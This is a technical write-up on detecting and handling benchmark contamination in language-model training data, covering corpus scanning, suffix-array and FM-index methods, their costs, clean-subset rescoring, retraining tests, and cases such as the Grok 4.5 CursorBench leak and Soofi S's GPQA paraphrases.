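The data for this stage had about 170,000 prompts, which decon could search in about six seconds at its published rate. A developer can guard against this kind of failure by checking the final training files and confirming that the reference set contains every benchmark whose score will be reported.

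## Checking a pre-training corpus of trillions of tokens

A pre-training corpus can hold hundreds of times as much text as a large post-training set. The K2 Team prepared 22 trillion tokens for its K2-Horizon models. At four characters per token, that is about 88 terabytes (TB), nearly 500 times the size of Amazon's 9 million instruction examples.

A developer can search this much text for benchmark items in two ways. The first is to index the benchmarks and scan the whole corpus once, as decon does. The second is to index the corpus itself, which takes longer and needs far more storage, but afterwards anyone can look up a new benchmark item without reading the corpus again.

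### Scanning the corpus

The index for a scan stays small even when it covers many benchmark items. The reference set in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* contains 303,139 items from 12 benchmarks. If each item adds 100 different n-grams, the index holds about 30 million.

Programs usually store the hashes of benchmark n-grams in a hash table, which uses each hash to calculate a numbered slot for its entry. The program can go straight to that slot, so a look-up takes about the same time however many benchmarks the table covers. With 8 bytes for each hash and 4 for an identification number, 30 million entries take 360 MB, or perhaps twice that with the empty slots that a hash table needs. An ordinary laptop has enough memory for this. The same table for the K2 corpus, where roughly one n-gram starts at every token, would take 264 TB.

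Scans are also easy to divide among machines because the program can check each document independently. Each machine loads a copy of the small index and reads its share of the corpus. decon has a server mode for this, and the Allen Institute's GitHub account, allenai, provides a script that sends batches of documents to the servers and collects the reports and cleaned files.

A Bloom filter takes even less memory than a hash table. It is a long row of bits, all set to 0 at the start. To add an n-gram, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets those bits to 1. To look up an n-gram from a training document, it checks the positions that the same functions pick. If any of those bits is 0, the n-gram is certainly not in the benchmarks. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but other n-grams may have set the same bits. With m bits,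 N stored n-grams and k hash functions, the chance of such a false alarm is about

p = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

A Bloom filter with 10 bits per n-gram and seven hash functions falsely reports a match for about 0.8% of the n-grams that aren't in it. A filter for 30 million benchmark n-grams would take only 38 megabytes, but looking up all 22 trillion n-grams in the K2 corpus would produce about 180 billion false matches. With 30 bits per n-gram and 21 hash functions, the filter takes about 113 megabytes and the false matches fall to about 12 million. A Bloom filter also doesn't record which benchmark item an n-gram came from, so it works best as a fast first test that rules out most of the corpus, with a hash table to check the rest.

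Many developers already use Bloom filters to remove duplicate text from their training data. *FLUX* uses a single filter across two web crawls to detect paragraphs that appear in both. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) used a Bloom filter for decontamination, dropping training documents that shared too many n-grams with their test data.

### What a scan costs

In allenai's example run, decon read 30 gigabytes in 176 seconds, not counting the time to build its index. The K2 corpus is about 2,900 times as large, so the same machine would take about six days to read it, and ten such machines would take about 14 hours.

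The example doesn't specify the hardware, but the cost of another pass over web data suggests a rough price. Ettinger and colleagues ran the initial 252.6 billion documents in Olmo 3's web corpus through simple filters, which removed highly repetitive pages, pages in other languages and so on. This took about 1,030 hours on rented machines and cost about $11,300, or $11 per hour. At that price, six days of scanning would cost about $1,600. Scanning the 5.93 trillion tokens on which the team pre-trained its 7-billion-parameter model would take 39 hours and cost about $420.

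These estimates could easily be too low, because a larger reference set produces more hits for the program to follow up, and machines may have to wait for data to arrive over a network. But even at ten times the estimate, scanning 22 trillion tokens would cost $16,000.

The scan also costs less if the developer runs it last, after discarding most of the text for other reasons. At decon's published rate of 34 microseconds per document, checking all 252.6 billion of Olmo 3's original web documents would take about 2,400 hours and cost $26,000, more than twice as much as the filtering. Filtering and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion documents, which would take about 92 hours and cost $1,000 to check.

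### Indexing the corpus with a suffix array

A scan checks only for the benchmarks in its reference set. If a new benchmark comes out a month later, the developer has to read all 88 TB again, unless they have built an index of the corpus.

The obvious approach, listing every n-gram in the corpus with its count, would take a lot of storage. Liu and colleagues estimate that for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of 5-grams alone would take 28 TB. Looking up 8-grams or 13-grams would require separate, even larger tables.

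Their search engine, infini-gram, uses a suffix array instead, which works for runs of any length. A suffix is the part of a text from some point to the end. The program alphabetically sorts the suffixes that begin at each word and stores their starting positions in that order. The phrase "to be or not to be" has six words, so it has six suffixes.

| Rank | Starting position | Suffix | Word before it |
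|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | be | to |
| 2 | 2 | be or not to be | to |
| 3 | 4 | not to be | or |
| 4 | 3 | or not to be | be |
| 5 | 5 | to be | not |
| 6 | 1 | to be or not to be | (none) |

The suffix array is the second column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. Because the suffixes are in alphabetical order, all those that start with the same phrase are next to each other. "To be" starts the suffixes at ranks 5 and 6, so it occurs twice, at positions 5 and 1. The program finds the first and last of these ranks by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has left to search. With 1.4 trillion tokens, it needs only about 41 halvings to find each rank.

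infini-gram stores 7 bytes for every token in the corpus: 2 for the token itself and 5 for its entry in the suffix array. Building the index for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, took about two days on one machine with 128 processors and filled 10 TB of disk space. The index stays on disk during searches, so the machine that runs them needs very little memory. Counting how often an n-gram occurs takes less than 20 milliseconds on average.

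If each item is 100 tokens long, MMLU's 14,042 test items contain about 1.3 million 8-grams. Looking them up one after another would take about seven hours. If building time grows in proportion to the text, an index of the K2 corpus would take a month to build on one machine and fill 154 TB, more than the corpus itself.

Developers may already have built something similar. To remove repeated passages from Olmo 3's web data, Ettinger and colleagues split 9.8 billion documents into 56 parts and built a suffix array for each. They used the arrays to find strings of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once. Developers could search the same arrays for benchmark items, but the arrays cover the text from before the repeated passages were deleted, so some matches would no longer be in the final corpus.

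A suffix array also fixes the form of the text at the time of indexing. If the indexed text keeps its original capital letters and punctuation, a search will miss a copy that differs in either. To catch such copies, the developer has to normalise the corpus before building the index. A scan, by contrast, can lower-case each document as it reads it, and the developer can change that rule for the next run.

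### Compressing the index

infini-gram mini, a later system, needs much less space. It uses an FM-index, which compresses the text and makes it searchable at the same time. Its index is only 44% of the size of the corpus, and a developer can recover the full text from it.

The FM-index is based on the last column of the table above, which lists the word before each suffix. In sorted order, the column is "to, to, or, be, not". Similar text tends to be preceded by the same word, so in a large corpus the column contains long runs of repeated entries and compresses well. The real index uses single characters instead of words.

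The program searches for a phrase backwards from its end, without storing the list of suffixes. If the phrase is "not to be", it starts with the suffixes that begin with "be", which are at ranks 1 and 2. The word before both of them is "to", so "to be" occurs twice. The program then needs the ranks of the two suffixes that begin with "to be". Four suffixes begin with words that come before "to" in the alphabet, so those that begin with "to" start at rank 5, and the two it needs are at ranks 5 and 6. The word before one of these is "not", and nothing comes before the other, so "not to be" occurs once.

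"Infini-gram mini" describes an index of 83 TB of web text and puts the time to build it at 99 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, or 19 hours on 137 such machines. Indexing the K2 corpus would take about 105 days on one machine, and the index would fill 39 TB. Scanning the corpus takes six days, so the index saves computing only if the developer would otherwise scan more than about 17 times. It can still be worth building for a quick answer about one benchmark, or for a public corpus that many people want to search.

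The smaller index is slower to read because the program has to reconstruct each matching document one character at a time. A document of 3,000 characters takes 1.8 seconds in a smaller corpus and 4.5 seconds in DCLM, whereas infini-gram takes milliseconds. The delay matters to a developer who wants to read thousands of matches and judge which are real.

### Using a search engine

Some researchers use ordinary search software, such as Elasticsearch, instead of building a special index. For each word, Elasticsearch stores a list of the documents that contain it. To find a phrase, it compares the lists for the phrase's words and looks for places where the words occur in the right order.

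*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents tools for examining training data, including an Elasticsearch index. Using them to check the public web corpus C4 for the 500 test items of COPA, a benchmark on cause and effect, took 48 seconds and cost about $0.10. But indexing such large collections can take days, and keeping the index searchable is expensive because a machine has to run all the time.

The index is also large. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) uses Elasticsearch to look for harmful content in FineWeb, another web corpus. For the Swiss German part, the index took up 0.35 GB, about three times the size of the 0.113 GB of data. At that ratio, an index of the K2 corpus would need over 270 TB. The real figure could be lower, because the ratio comes from a very small sample and the original files may have been compressed.

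### What infini-gram mini found on the web

Because new searches of an index take little compute, the infini-gram mini team uses its index to keep a public record of contamination, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. It covers several corpora and recent releases from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. Anyone can submit another benchmark for checking.

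The table shows the percentage of items that count as "dirty" under infini-gram mini's 80% cut-off. For large benchmarks, the developers checked a sample of 1,000 items. The Pile is an open corpus from 2020, the text in DCLM goes up to 2022, and the last three columns are Common Crawl releases from the spring and early summer of 2025.

| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM | Crawl 2025-18 | Crawl 2025-21 | Crawl 2025-26 |
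|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 13.2 | 28.4 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.8 | 34.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| MGSM | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 6.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| HumanEval | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The most striking result is for GSM8K, which rose from 0.7% in one crawl to 74.2% in the next and then fell to 7.3%. MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K problems in several languages, rose and fell in the same crawls. The most likely explanation is that the crawler picked up one or more pages containing most of the test set. A developer who checked only the earlier crawl would have concluded that GSM8K was almost absent from the web. Developers usually combine many crawls (Ettinger and colleagues used 104), and one contaminated crawl is enough to put the benchmark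 into the corpus.

DCLM contains more of MMLU, ARC-Challenge and SQuAD than any of the three recent crawls does. It draws on about ten years of crawls, and its developers kept only the pages that a quality filter rated highly. The SQuAD figure is hard to interpret because it counts copies of the test's Wikipedia passages rather than its questions.

None of the 30 AIME 2024 problems were in the two older corpora, which were collected before the problems were written. A year after the competition, 12 of them were in a single crawl.

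The developers also had a language model sort the dirty items from three of the corpora. The question and its correct answer both appeared word for word in 72.5% of cases in the Pile, 82.6% in DCLM and 58% in an early 2025 crawl, so a model could learn the answer from most of these matches. The question appeared without the answer in 18.1%, 10.9% and 30.2% of cases, respectively. Only 1% to 3.1% were false positives, usually very short questions that matched unrelated text.

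The rates for other benchmarks are probably too low, because the search counts a copy only if it matches most of the item exactly, including capitalization and spacing. HumanEval's problems are code, which often loses its line breaks and indentation when a program extracts text from a web page. HellaSwag's rate in DCLM is 0.0%, although the Gaperon team found many partial copies in OLMo 2's training data, which includes DCLM.

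### Searching the whole corpus by meaning

Scans and corpus indexes both look for identical text. Searching by meaning requires an embedding of every passage, which takes a lot of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes in 384 GPU-hours. At that speed, the K2 corpus would take roughly 130,000 GPU-hours.

Embedding the corpus takes a lot of computation because every token has to pass through a neural network. The researchers' embedding model has 8 billion parameters, so it uses about as much computation to read a token as a language model of that size. Training such a language model takes around three times as much per token, because the program also has to compute how to adjust the parameters. A smaller embedding model would need less computation but might miss more of the reworded questions.

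A 1% sample, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues took, can show whether semantic duplicates are common, but it can't establish that a particular test question is absent. If the corpus contains one copy of a question, a 1% sample has a 1% chance of including it. With 100 copies scattered through the corpus, the chance of including at least one is still only 63%. Exact matching on a sample has the same limitation, but a developer can easily run exact matching on the whole corpus.

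### What "expensive" means

The next table compares the estimates for a 22-trillion-token corpus. The last row gives the time needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the same text at 7,700 tokens per second per GPU, the speed Ettinger and colleagues report for Olmo 3.

| Task | Computing time | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with decon | 143 machine-hours | Under 1 gigabyte |
| Suffix array (infini-gram) | 750 machine-hours | 154 TB |
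| FM-index (infini-gram mini) | 2,500 machine-hours | 39 TB |
| Embedding every passage | 130,000 GPU-hours | Embeddings of all passages |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model | 790,000 GPU-hours | |

The figures are only rough guides because the machines differ, but the gaps are very large. A scan takes about 15,000 times as long as checking a million post-training examples, so a developer can't repeat it after every small change to the data. The scan is still cheap compared with training. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, training the model would cost about $1.6 million, a thousand times as much as the scan.

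Embedding the corpus would take about a sixth as many GPU-hours as training the 7-billion-parameter model. For a 32-billion-parameter model, which needs four or five times as much computation per token, the share would be closer to 4%. A large company could do this, but it would have less GPU time for training or experiments.

For exact matching, computing time is therefore a weak reason to skip the check. It is harder to prepare the reference set, keep the data in a form the program can read, move tens of terabytes between machines, investigate odd results and rewrite the affected files. The K2 Team had to extend decon with a stage that removes contaminated documents. Developers have to repeat some of this work each time they add a dataset or a benchmark.

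### What developers do in practice

*K2-Horizon* describes one of the most extensive checks of pre-training data that a developer has published. The team used decon to scan every data source for items from all 208 benchmarks in its registry. It started from shared runs of eight tokens instead of the default five and counted a document as contaminated if it scored at least 0.85.

The team then removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. There were 197,149 such matches, in 88,625 documents from 30 datasets. About 172,000 of them were nearly exact copies, scoring 0.95 or higher. MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches, while AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond had none. About two thirds of the documents came from four datasets, two of them web collections, so a developer with little time could learn a lot by checking the worst sources first.

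Any documents that matched the other benchmarks in the registry stayed in the data. They don't affect the team's own scores, but anyone who later tests the models on one of those benchmarks may get an inflated result. The team had already run the search, so removing these documents too would have taken little extra computation, although the team would first have had to check more matches for false positives.

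The count of removed documents also excludes 8,462 contaminated documents in two datasets, the instruction examples for reasoning and a collection of Arabic text, because the team hadn't finished removing matches from those datasets. *K2-Horizon* doesn't specify whether the removals came before training. If some came afterwards, the published data is cleaner than the data the models were trained on.

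Ettinger and colleagues checked Olmo 3's data only from midtraining onwards, because models memorise data more strongly late in training. They don't mention cost, which would have been a poor reason to skip the pre-training data, since scanning it for the 7-billion-parameter model would have added about $420 to a web-filtering bill of $11,300. Midtraining reuses some of the best web pages from pre-training, so the check covered those pages. The rest of the pre-training data was not checked, and a benchmark that appears there many times could still affect the models' scores.

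Some other teams have scanned all their training data. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* describes a scan of 630 million documents from DCLM. The scan removed every document that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark, which came to about 820,000 documents, or 0.13% of the total. The highest rate in any K2 dataset was 0.026%. The difference is probably mainly due to the matching rules, because a single stock phrase of 13 words counts as a match under the 13-gram rule but is far too short to count under K2's.

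Users of public datasets can't assume that someone has already done the check. Idahl and colleagues removed contaminated documents from their English source text for a controlled experiment, but they didn't decontaminate the corpus they released, which contains translations of web text into 36 languages. An exact-match check against English benchmarks would find little in those translations. Scanning the English originals before translating them would be much easier, since one scan would cover every language.

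### Why the check has to come before training

A scan takes about the same amount of compute before and after training, but it is more useful before, because the developer can still delete contaminated documents before the model learns from them.

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3's training data had a bug that affected long documents such as books, and by the time the developers found it, retraining the model was too expensive. They measured the remaining overlaps and dropped five benchmarks from the report, four based on Wikipedia text and one on children's books, because the training data contained almost all of their text.

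A test with planted benchmark items might have exposed the bug, but only if some of the files were long enough. The test should include a book-length document with an item in the middle, and files in every format in the corpus. The developer can then run the check again on the cleaned data and should find no matches. For a corpus the size of K2's, that second scan would cost about another $1,600, far less than training on the wrong files.

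A scan can't include benchmarks that don't exist yet. A benchmark released after the developer collected the training data can still overlap with that data, because its questions may be older than the benchmark. Many MMLU questions come from practice exams that were already online, and SWE-bench uses real software problems from GitHub. When a developer tests an existing model on a new benchmark, someone should search the old training data for the benchmark's items. A corpus index is most useful here, because it cuts the search from days to hours. Without one, the developer can collect several new benchmarks and scan for all of them in one pass. Either way, the developer has to keep an exact copy of the training data.

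### Blocked addresses and canary strings

One even cheaper way to remove some benchmark items is to block the web addresses where people publish benchmarks, which doesn't require comparing any questions. Most developers already discard pages from a list of unwanted addresses, such as those of adult websites. For Olmo 3, this step took 1.7% of the processing time for web data, or about $190. Adding the addresses of pages that host benchmark files to the list would cost almost nothing.

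The blocklist must cover more than the official pages. infini-gram mini found benchmark questions on quiz websites, in blog posts and in research papers that quoted them as examples. Blocking the official MMLU files would not have kept the quiz site with MMLU questions out of DCLM. Blocking a whole site may also remove much useful text. GitHub, for example, hosts many benchmarks but is also one of the main sources of code for training.

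The other check that takes little compute relies on benchmark creators, who can put a canary string, a long random identifier, in each file and ask developers to discard any document that contains it. The identifier is so long that it almost never occurs by chance, so the check needs no threshold and produces almost no false positives. BIG-bench, the collection from which Big Bench Hard comes, has a canary string in its files. Parts of BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results.

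A canary string works only if it stays with the questions. It usually appears once in a file, so it disappears when someone copies a single question to a website or converts the file to another format. The developer's own filters can also remove it, because many of them delete individual lines and keep the rest of the page. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, removed lines with too many digits, and a canary string may be mostly digits. If a filter deletes that line but keeps the questions, a later search for the string will find nothing. Developers should therefore search the original documents for canary strings before any other cleaning.

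## What to do when a match is found

A developer who finds benchmark items before training mainly has to decide how much other text to delete with them. After training, the developer usually has to decide which score to publish, if any.

### How much to delete

The smallest deletion is the matching text itself. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did this for MMLU and HellaSwag in *DataComp-LM*, the paper that introduced the DCLM web dataset. They flagged a page if it contained a question and at least one of its answer options, then cut out the matched strings and kept the rest. Some MMLU questions include a long passage that websites format differently, so for MMLU they searched only for the last sentence of each question. This finds more copies, but it also flagged many pages by mistake. The mistakes did little harm because each wrongly flagged page lost only a few lines.

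The remaining text can still reveal the answer. If a quiz page follows the lens question with an explanation of why the mirror is concave, deleting the question and its options leaves the explanation in place. For GPT-3, OpenAI deleted each matching 13-word run together with a 200-character window around it, and discarded a document only if the cuts split it into more than ten pieces. It had first discarded every document with a match, but false positives removed too many books.

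For ordinary web pages, deleting the whole document is simpler than cutting out the matching text, and it leaves no fragments. It usually removes little data. Even the broad rule in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, where one shared 13-gram is enough to delete a document, removed only 0.13% of the documents. In post-training data, a document is often a single question with a response, so there is little else to save. Cutting out the matching text makes more sense for books and other long documents.

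Sometimes a developer should consider dropping an entire source. In the Amazon data, all 3,321 examples that matched Terminal-Bench came from one synthetic dataset. If the makers of such a dataset started from benchmark questions, it probably also contains reworded versions that the check didn't flag. The developer can usually tell whether the rest is worth keeping by reading some of the unflagged examples and finding out how the dataset was made.

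People who publish a dataset for others have a reason to leave matches in it. Li and colleagues released their pool of 240 trillion tokens with the benchmark items still in it, along with tools for finding them, so that researchers could study the effects of contamination. Anyone who trains on the pool then has to check for matches themselves.

A developer also has to decide whether to delete a benchmark's training split. Training on it is legitimate and may teach the model something useful, but the resulting score is hard to compare with that of a model that hasn't practiced on that kind of question. A developer who presents the benchmark as a test of general ability should delete the training split too, and one who keeps it should say so next to the score.

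### Scoring the model without the flagged items

OpenAI introduced the clean-subset comparison for GPT-3. If the full and clean scores were close, it concluded that contamination had little effect. If the clean score was lower, it suspected the full score was inflated. Most benchmarks showed almost no change, including some with more than half of their items flagged. OpenAI marked the scores for PIQA and for Winograd, a test of what pronouns refer to, with an asterisk.

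The comparison has a serious weakness. As with GPT-4's LSAT questions, the flagged items may be easier or harder than the others. Let c be the share of items flagged, a the model's accuracy on the clean items and m its accuracy on the flagged ones. Let b be the accuracy it would have had on the flagged items without seeing them in training. The estimated performance gain is then the sum of two effects:

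c(m − a) = c(m − b) + c(b − a).

The first term on the right is the score inflation from memorization. The second comes from the difference in difficulty between flagged and unflagged items, and it is negative if the flagged items are harder. Rescoring gives only the sum of the two terms, because nobody has observed b.

In the following example, the two effects cancel out.

| | Items | Correct with the leak | Correct without the leak |
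|---|---|---|---|
| Clean items | 800 | 560 (70%) | 560 (70%) |
| Flagged items | 200 | 140 (70%) | 100 (50%) |
| Whole benchmark | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 660 (66%) |

The leak added 4 points, but the developer sees a full score of 70% and a clean score of 70%, and would probably conclude that it did nothing. It is just as easy to see a gain from memorisation when there was none. If the flagged items were easy enough for the model to answer 85% of them unaided, the full score would be 73% and the estimated gain would be 3 points.

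GPT-3's developers acknowledged this problem but thought it unlikely to explain their results, because so many benchmarks showed almost no change and the two effects would have had to cancel out each time. That argument is reasonable for a large set of benchmarks, but it doesn't help someone who has tested only one or two.

A second model can provide a rough estimate of b. Suppose a model that has never seen the flagged items gets 60% of the clean items right and 40% of the flagged ones. The flagged items then appear about 20 points harder, so the first model should have scored about 50% on them instead of 70%. This assumes the gap is the same for both models. It also requires a model known to be uncontaminated, which is hard to find for a popular benchmark.

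### DataComp-LM's two answers for HellaSwag

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared scores with and without "dirty" items for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 billion tokens of DCLM. They covered MMLU and 22 other tests. Following Llama 2's cut-offs, they counted an item as dirty if more than 80% of its tokens were in runs of 10 or more tokens shared with the training data. Leaving out the dirty items made very little difference, and the size of the change had no clear relation to the share of dirty items. On BoolQ and SQuAD, which had many dirty items, the model did slightly better on the rest. As with GPT-3, most of these matches were probably passages without their questions.

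Keeping only the "clean" items (below 20%) again had little effect on most scores, but HellaSwag's changed notably. This result alone does not show whether the model had memorised some of the items or the clean ones were different.

For HellaSwag and MMLU, the researchers had also trained the model again after deleting the matched strings from the data. HellaSwag rose from 77.9% to 78.4%, and MMLU from 51.8% to 52.7%. Neither score fell, so complete copies of the questions probably hadn't inflated them. For HellaSwag, this suggests the clean items differ from the others in difficulty. But the researchers deleted only questions found in full with one of their options, while the 20% cut-off also counts shorter overlaps. Partial copies, which the Gaperon team found in large numbers, may have stayed in the data and helped both models.

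The small increases are within what another training run might produce by chance, so they are not evidence that decontamination improves a model. Li and colleagues say they couldn't sufficiently explore this variation between runs.

### Removing the matches and training again

Retraining avoids the problem of difficulty because both models answer the same items. The difference between their scores on the full benchmark estimates the inflation, c(m − b), although random differences between training runs add noise.

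*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* used this design to test a method that selects the 20% of training documents whose word frequencies best fit a group of seven benchmarks, including HellaSwag, PIQA and SciQ. Models trained on the selected text do better on those benchmarks than models trained on a random 20%. This improvement could come from the method picking out pages that contain the test questions.

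To find out, the researchers deleted the documents that their 13-gram scan of DCLM had flagged. They used each method again to select 20% of the remaining documents, and trained 1.34-billion-parameter models from scratch on 70 billion tokens. A sample of one million documents from each new selection contained no matches. The table gives the average accuracy on the seven benchmarks. DSIR is an older selection method they included for comparison.

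| Training data | New method | Random selection | DSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.39 | 58.26 | 59.42 |
| Matches removed | 62.17 | 58.77 | 59.88 |

The new method's lead over random selection shrank from 4.13 to 3.40 points. The researchers attribute the changes to noise, and their other results support this. Across three random seeds of the original training, the standard deviation was 0.26 points for the new method and 0.56 for random selection. The change in the lead depends on four training runs, two with each method, so its standard deviation is about 0.9 points, more than the 0.73-point drop. Contamination that a 13-gram check can find therefore can't explain most of the lead, but it could still explain a few tenths of a point, or even a whole point. Ruling that out would take more runs.

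The researchers also rescored the original models without the 161 flagged items, out of 36,934. The lead hardly changed, going from 4.13 to 4.16 points. Rescoring is much less noisy than retraining because the models stay the same, but it can only correct for the items that the check flagged. Suppose a quiz page contains ten test questions and the check flags only three. Rescoring leaves the other seven in the clean subset, where they still inflate the score, whereas deleting the page and retraining removes the effect of all ten.

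Retraining still depends on the check finding the page. This check was case-sensitive, so it could miss a question that a website had printed in capitals.

As in Olmo 3's matched runs, a score can also fall after retraining because the model has trained on fewer examples of the task. A developer can test for this by removing similar but unmatched examples from the data and training a third model on what remains.

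The cost of retraining depends on the size of the model. Li and colleagues give 7,300 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens, or about $15,000 at $2 per hour. Judging by their figures for smaller models, each 1.34-billion-parameter run would take about 560 GPU-hours and cost $1,100. Few developers would fully retrain their largest model for this purpose. They could test a small version, but larger models memorise more from the same number of copies, so finding no effect in the small one would be weak evidence that the full-size model is unaffected. Repeating only midtraining or post-training with the full-size model may be more informative.

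### What a usable report contains

Li and colleagues ask for a decontamination report with every dataset submitted to their DCLM competition. A good report lets others repeat the check and judge what it could have missed. The next table shows a possible report, using the figures for the new selection method in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks and splits | 12 benchmarks, all splits, 303,139 items |
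| Text compared | Passage, question and every option, without a separate answer field |
| Normalisation | Unicode variants merged, punctuation removed, capital letters kept |
| Rule and threshold | One shared run of 13 words |
| Stages checked | Pre-training (the models had no later stages) |
| Documents removed | About 820,000 of 630 million (0.13%) |
| Full score and clean score | Lead over random selection: 4.13 and 4.16 points |
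| Score after retraining | 62.17%, compared with 62.39% before |

Reporting how many documents matched each benchmark would also help, since a count of zero can mean that the benchmark failed to load. If a model has several training stages, the developer should also list any that nobody checked.

A developer should publish both the full and the clean score. Readers need the full score to compare the model with others, because most published results cover the whole benchmark. The clean score can't replace it because each developer's clean subset depends on their own training data, so two clean scores may cover quite different questions. If developers also published the identifiers of the flagged items, anyone could rescore several models on the questions that were clean for all of them.

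Withdrawing a benchmark is the better choice when too few of its items are clean. With 50 clean items and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 7 points, so the score on them is too imprecise to be very useful. Withdrawal also makes sense when the leaked material could help with every task, because then no subset is clean.

### Cursor's caveat on Grok 4.5

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, faced this problem in July 2026 with its own benchmark, CursorBench. The benchmark tests whether models can carry out programming tasks taken from real sessions with the tool. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), Cursor's engineers record questions they have asked a model and use the code changes they then submitted as the answers. The tasks come from private code, which makes them less likely to be in a model's training data already.

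That protection failed when Cursor helped train Grok 4.5, a joint project with SpaceXAI. Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its codebase. It said that this gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, that the exact impact was unclear, and that it had removed the data for future models. It left the CursorBench score out of the announcement.

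Cursor did publish the score on its leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2, with an asterisk and the same explanation, so readers can see the number and know not to rely on the comparison. At its "High" setting, Grok 4.5 scored 66.7%, tying Anthropic's Opus 5 at the same setting. In the caveat, Cursor doesn't say how much of the benchmark uses the leaked code, or whether the snapshot included any of the engineers' solutions. Even without the solutions, a model that has seen the code may find the right files more easily. There is no obvious clean subset unless some tasks involve other code. An exact-match check for the task descriptions could have missed the leak, because a codebase doesn't normally contain the questions that engineers ask about it.

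The next model's score doesn't show how large the advantage was. tbreak, a technology site, reports that Grok 4.6 scored 69.9% on the same version of the benchmark. If its training data didn't include the snapshot, a model can evidently reach this level without it. But Grok 4.6 also did much better than Grok 4.5 on other programming tests, so Grok 4.5 might not have reached this level without the leak. tbreak also says that Grok 4.6 "builds on Grok 4.5". If this means that training continued from the older model, Grok 4.6 may have kept some of what that model learned from the snapshot.

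Cursor has since released CursorBench 4.0 with new, longer tasks, and its leaderboard lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not 4.5. Grok 4.6 was 2.7 points ahead of the best result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the old version, but their best results on the new one are almost level, at 41.4% and 41.7%. A leftover advantage on the old tasks could explain the smaller gap, but so could the change in the kind of task. Testing a version of Grok 4.5 trained without the snapshot would give a much clearer answer.

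## What exact matching cannot find

Exact matching can miss a rewritten benchmark question, and a model trained on the rewritten version may still learn the answer. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* warned in 2024 that altered copies of a test set could get past decontamination.

### Reworded questions

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* gives an example from GSM8K. In the test problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs, Janet "consumes" three for "her morning meal", and the other sentences change in similar ways. The answer is $18 in both. The two texts never share more than four words in a row, so even a search for five-word runs would find nothing.

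In this 2023 study, the researchers used GPT-4 to reword whole test sets. If a string check still matched a question to the original, they had GPT-4 reword it again. They then finetuned small models on the reworded questions. The table shows how their 13-billion-parameter models scored on the original questions.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 2 | 54.8% | 85.9% |
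| GSM8K | Llama 2 | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval. A 13-billion-parameter model from 2023 was surely not a better programmer than GPT-4, so the new scores must come largely from recall.

The contamination was extreme, though. The models were trained on a reworded version of every test question, and the MMLU training went through the data 16 times. The experiment proves that a leak can invalidate a score without triggering a string check, but it doesn't measure the effect of a few stray paraphrases. In the Hubble experiments, where the paraphrased MMLU questions were included in pre-training, accuracy on the originals stayed at chance level.

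The researchers also searched public training sets, using embeddings to find similar texts and GPT-4 to judge them. They found reworded versions of 769 of the 5,000 MATH test problems in MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics exercises. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming examples written by an OpenAI model, contained versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems.

Even a developer who trains only on MATH's official training split will train on equivalents of 79 test problems. For example, one test problem is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", and a training problem is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?"

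### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

In July 2026, the German research consortium that built Soofi S, a large model for German and English, confirmed that it had trained the model on reworded test questions by mistake. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened.

The team had prepared a dataset called QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrased questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training split. Its publishers released all its questions as one set, which Hugging Face, a dataset hosting site, labels "train" by default. The team's program chose splits by name, so it paraphrased the GPQA test questions, including the GPQA Diamond subset, and translated them into German. Outsiders noticed the questions in the published dataset shortly after the model came out.

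QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the second-stage training data. During that stage, the model's GPQA Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Its MMLU score on science and technology subjects rose by 9 points and its HumanEval score by 18, so the GPQA improvement didn't look suspicious. Droste and colleagues point out that a diluted leak like this looks the same as real progress on a graph of scores.

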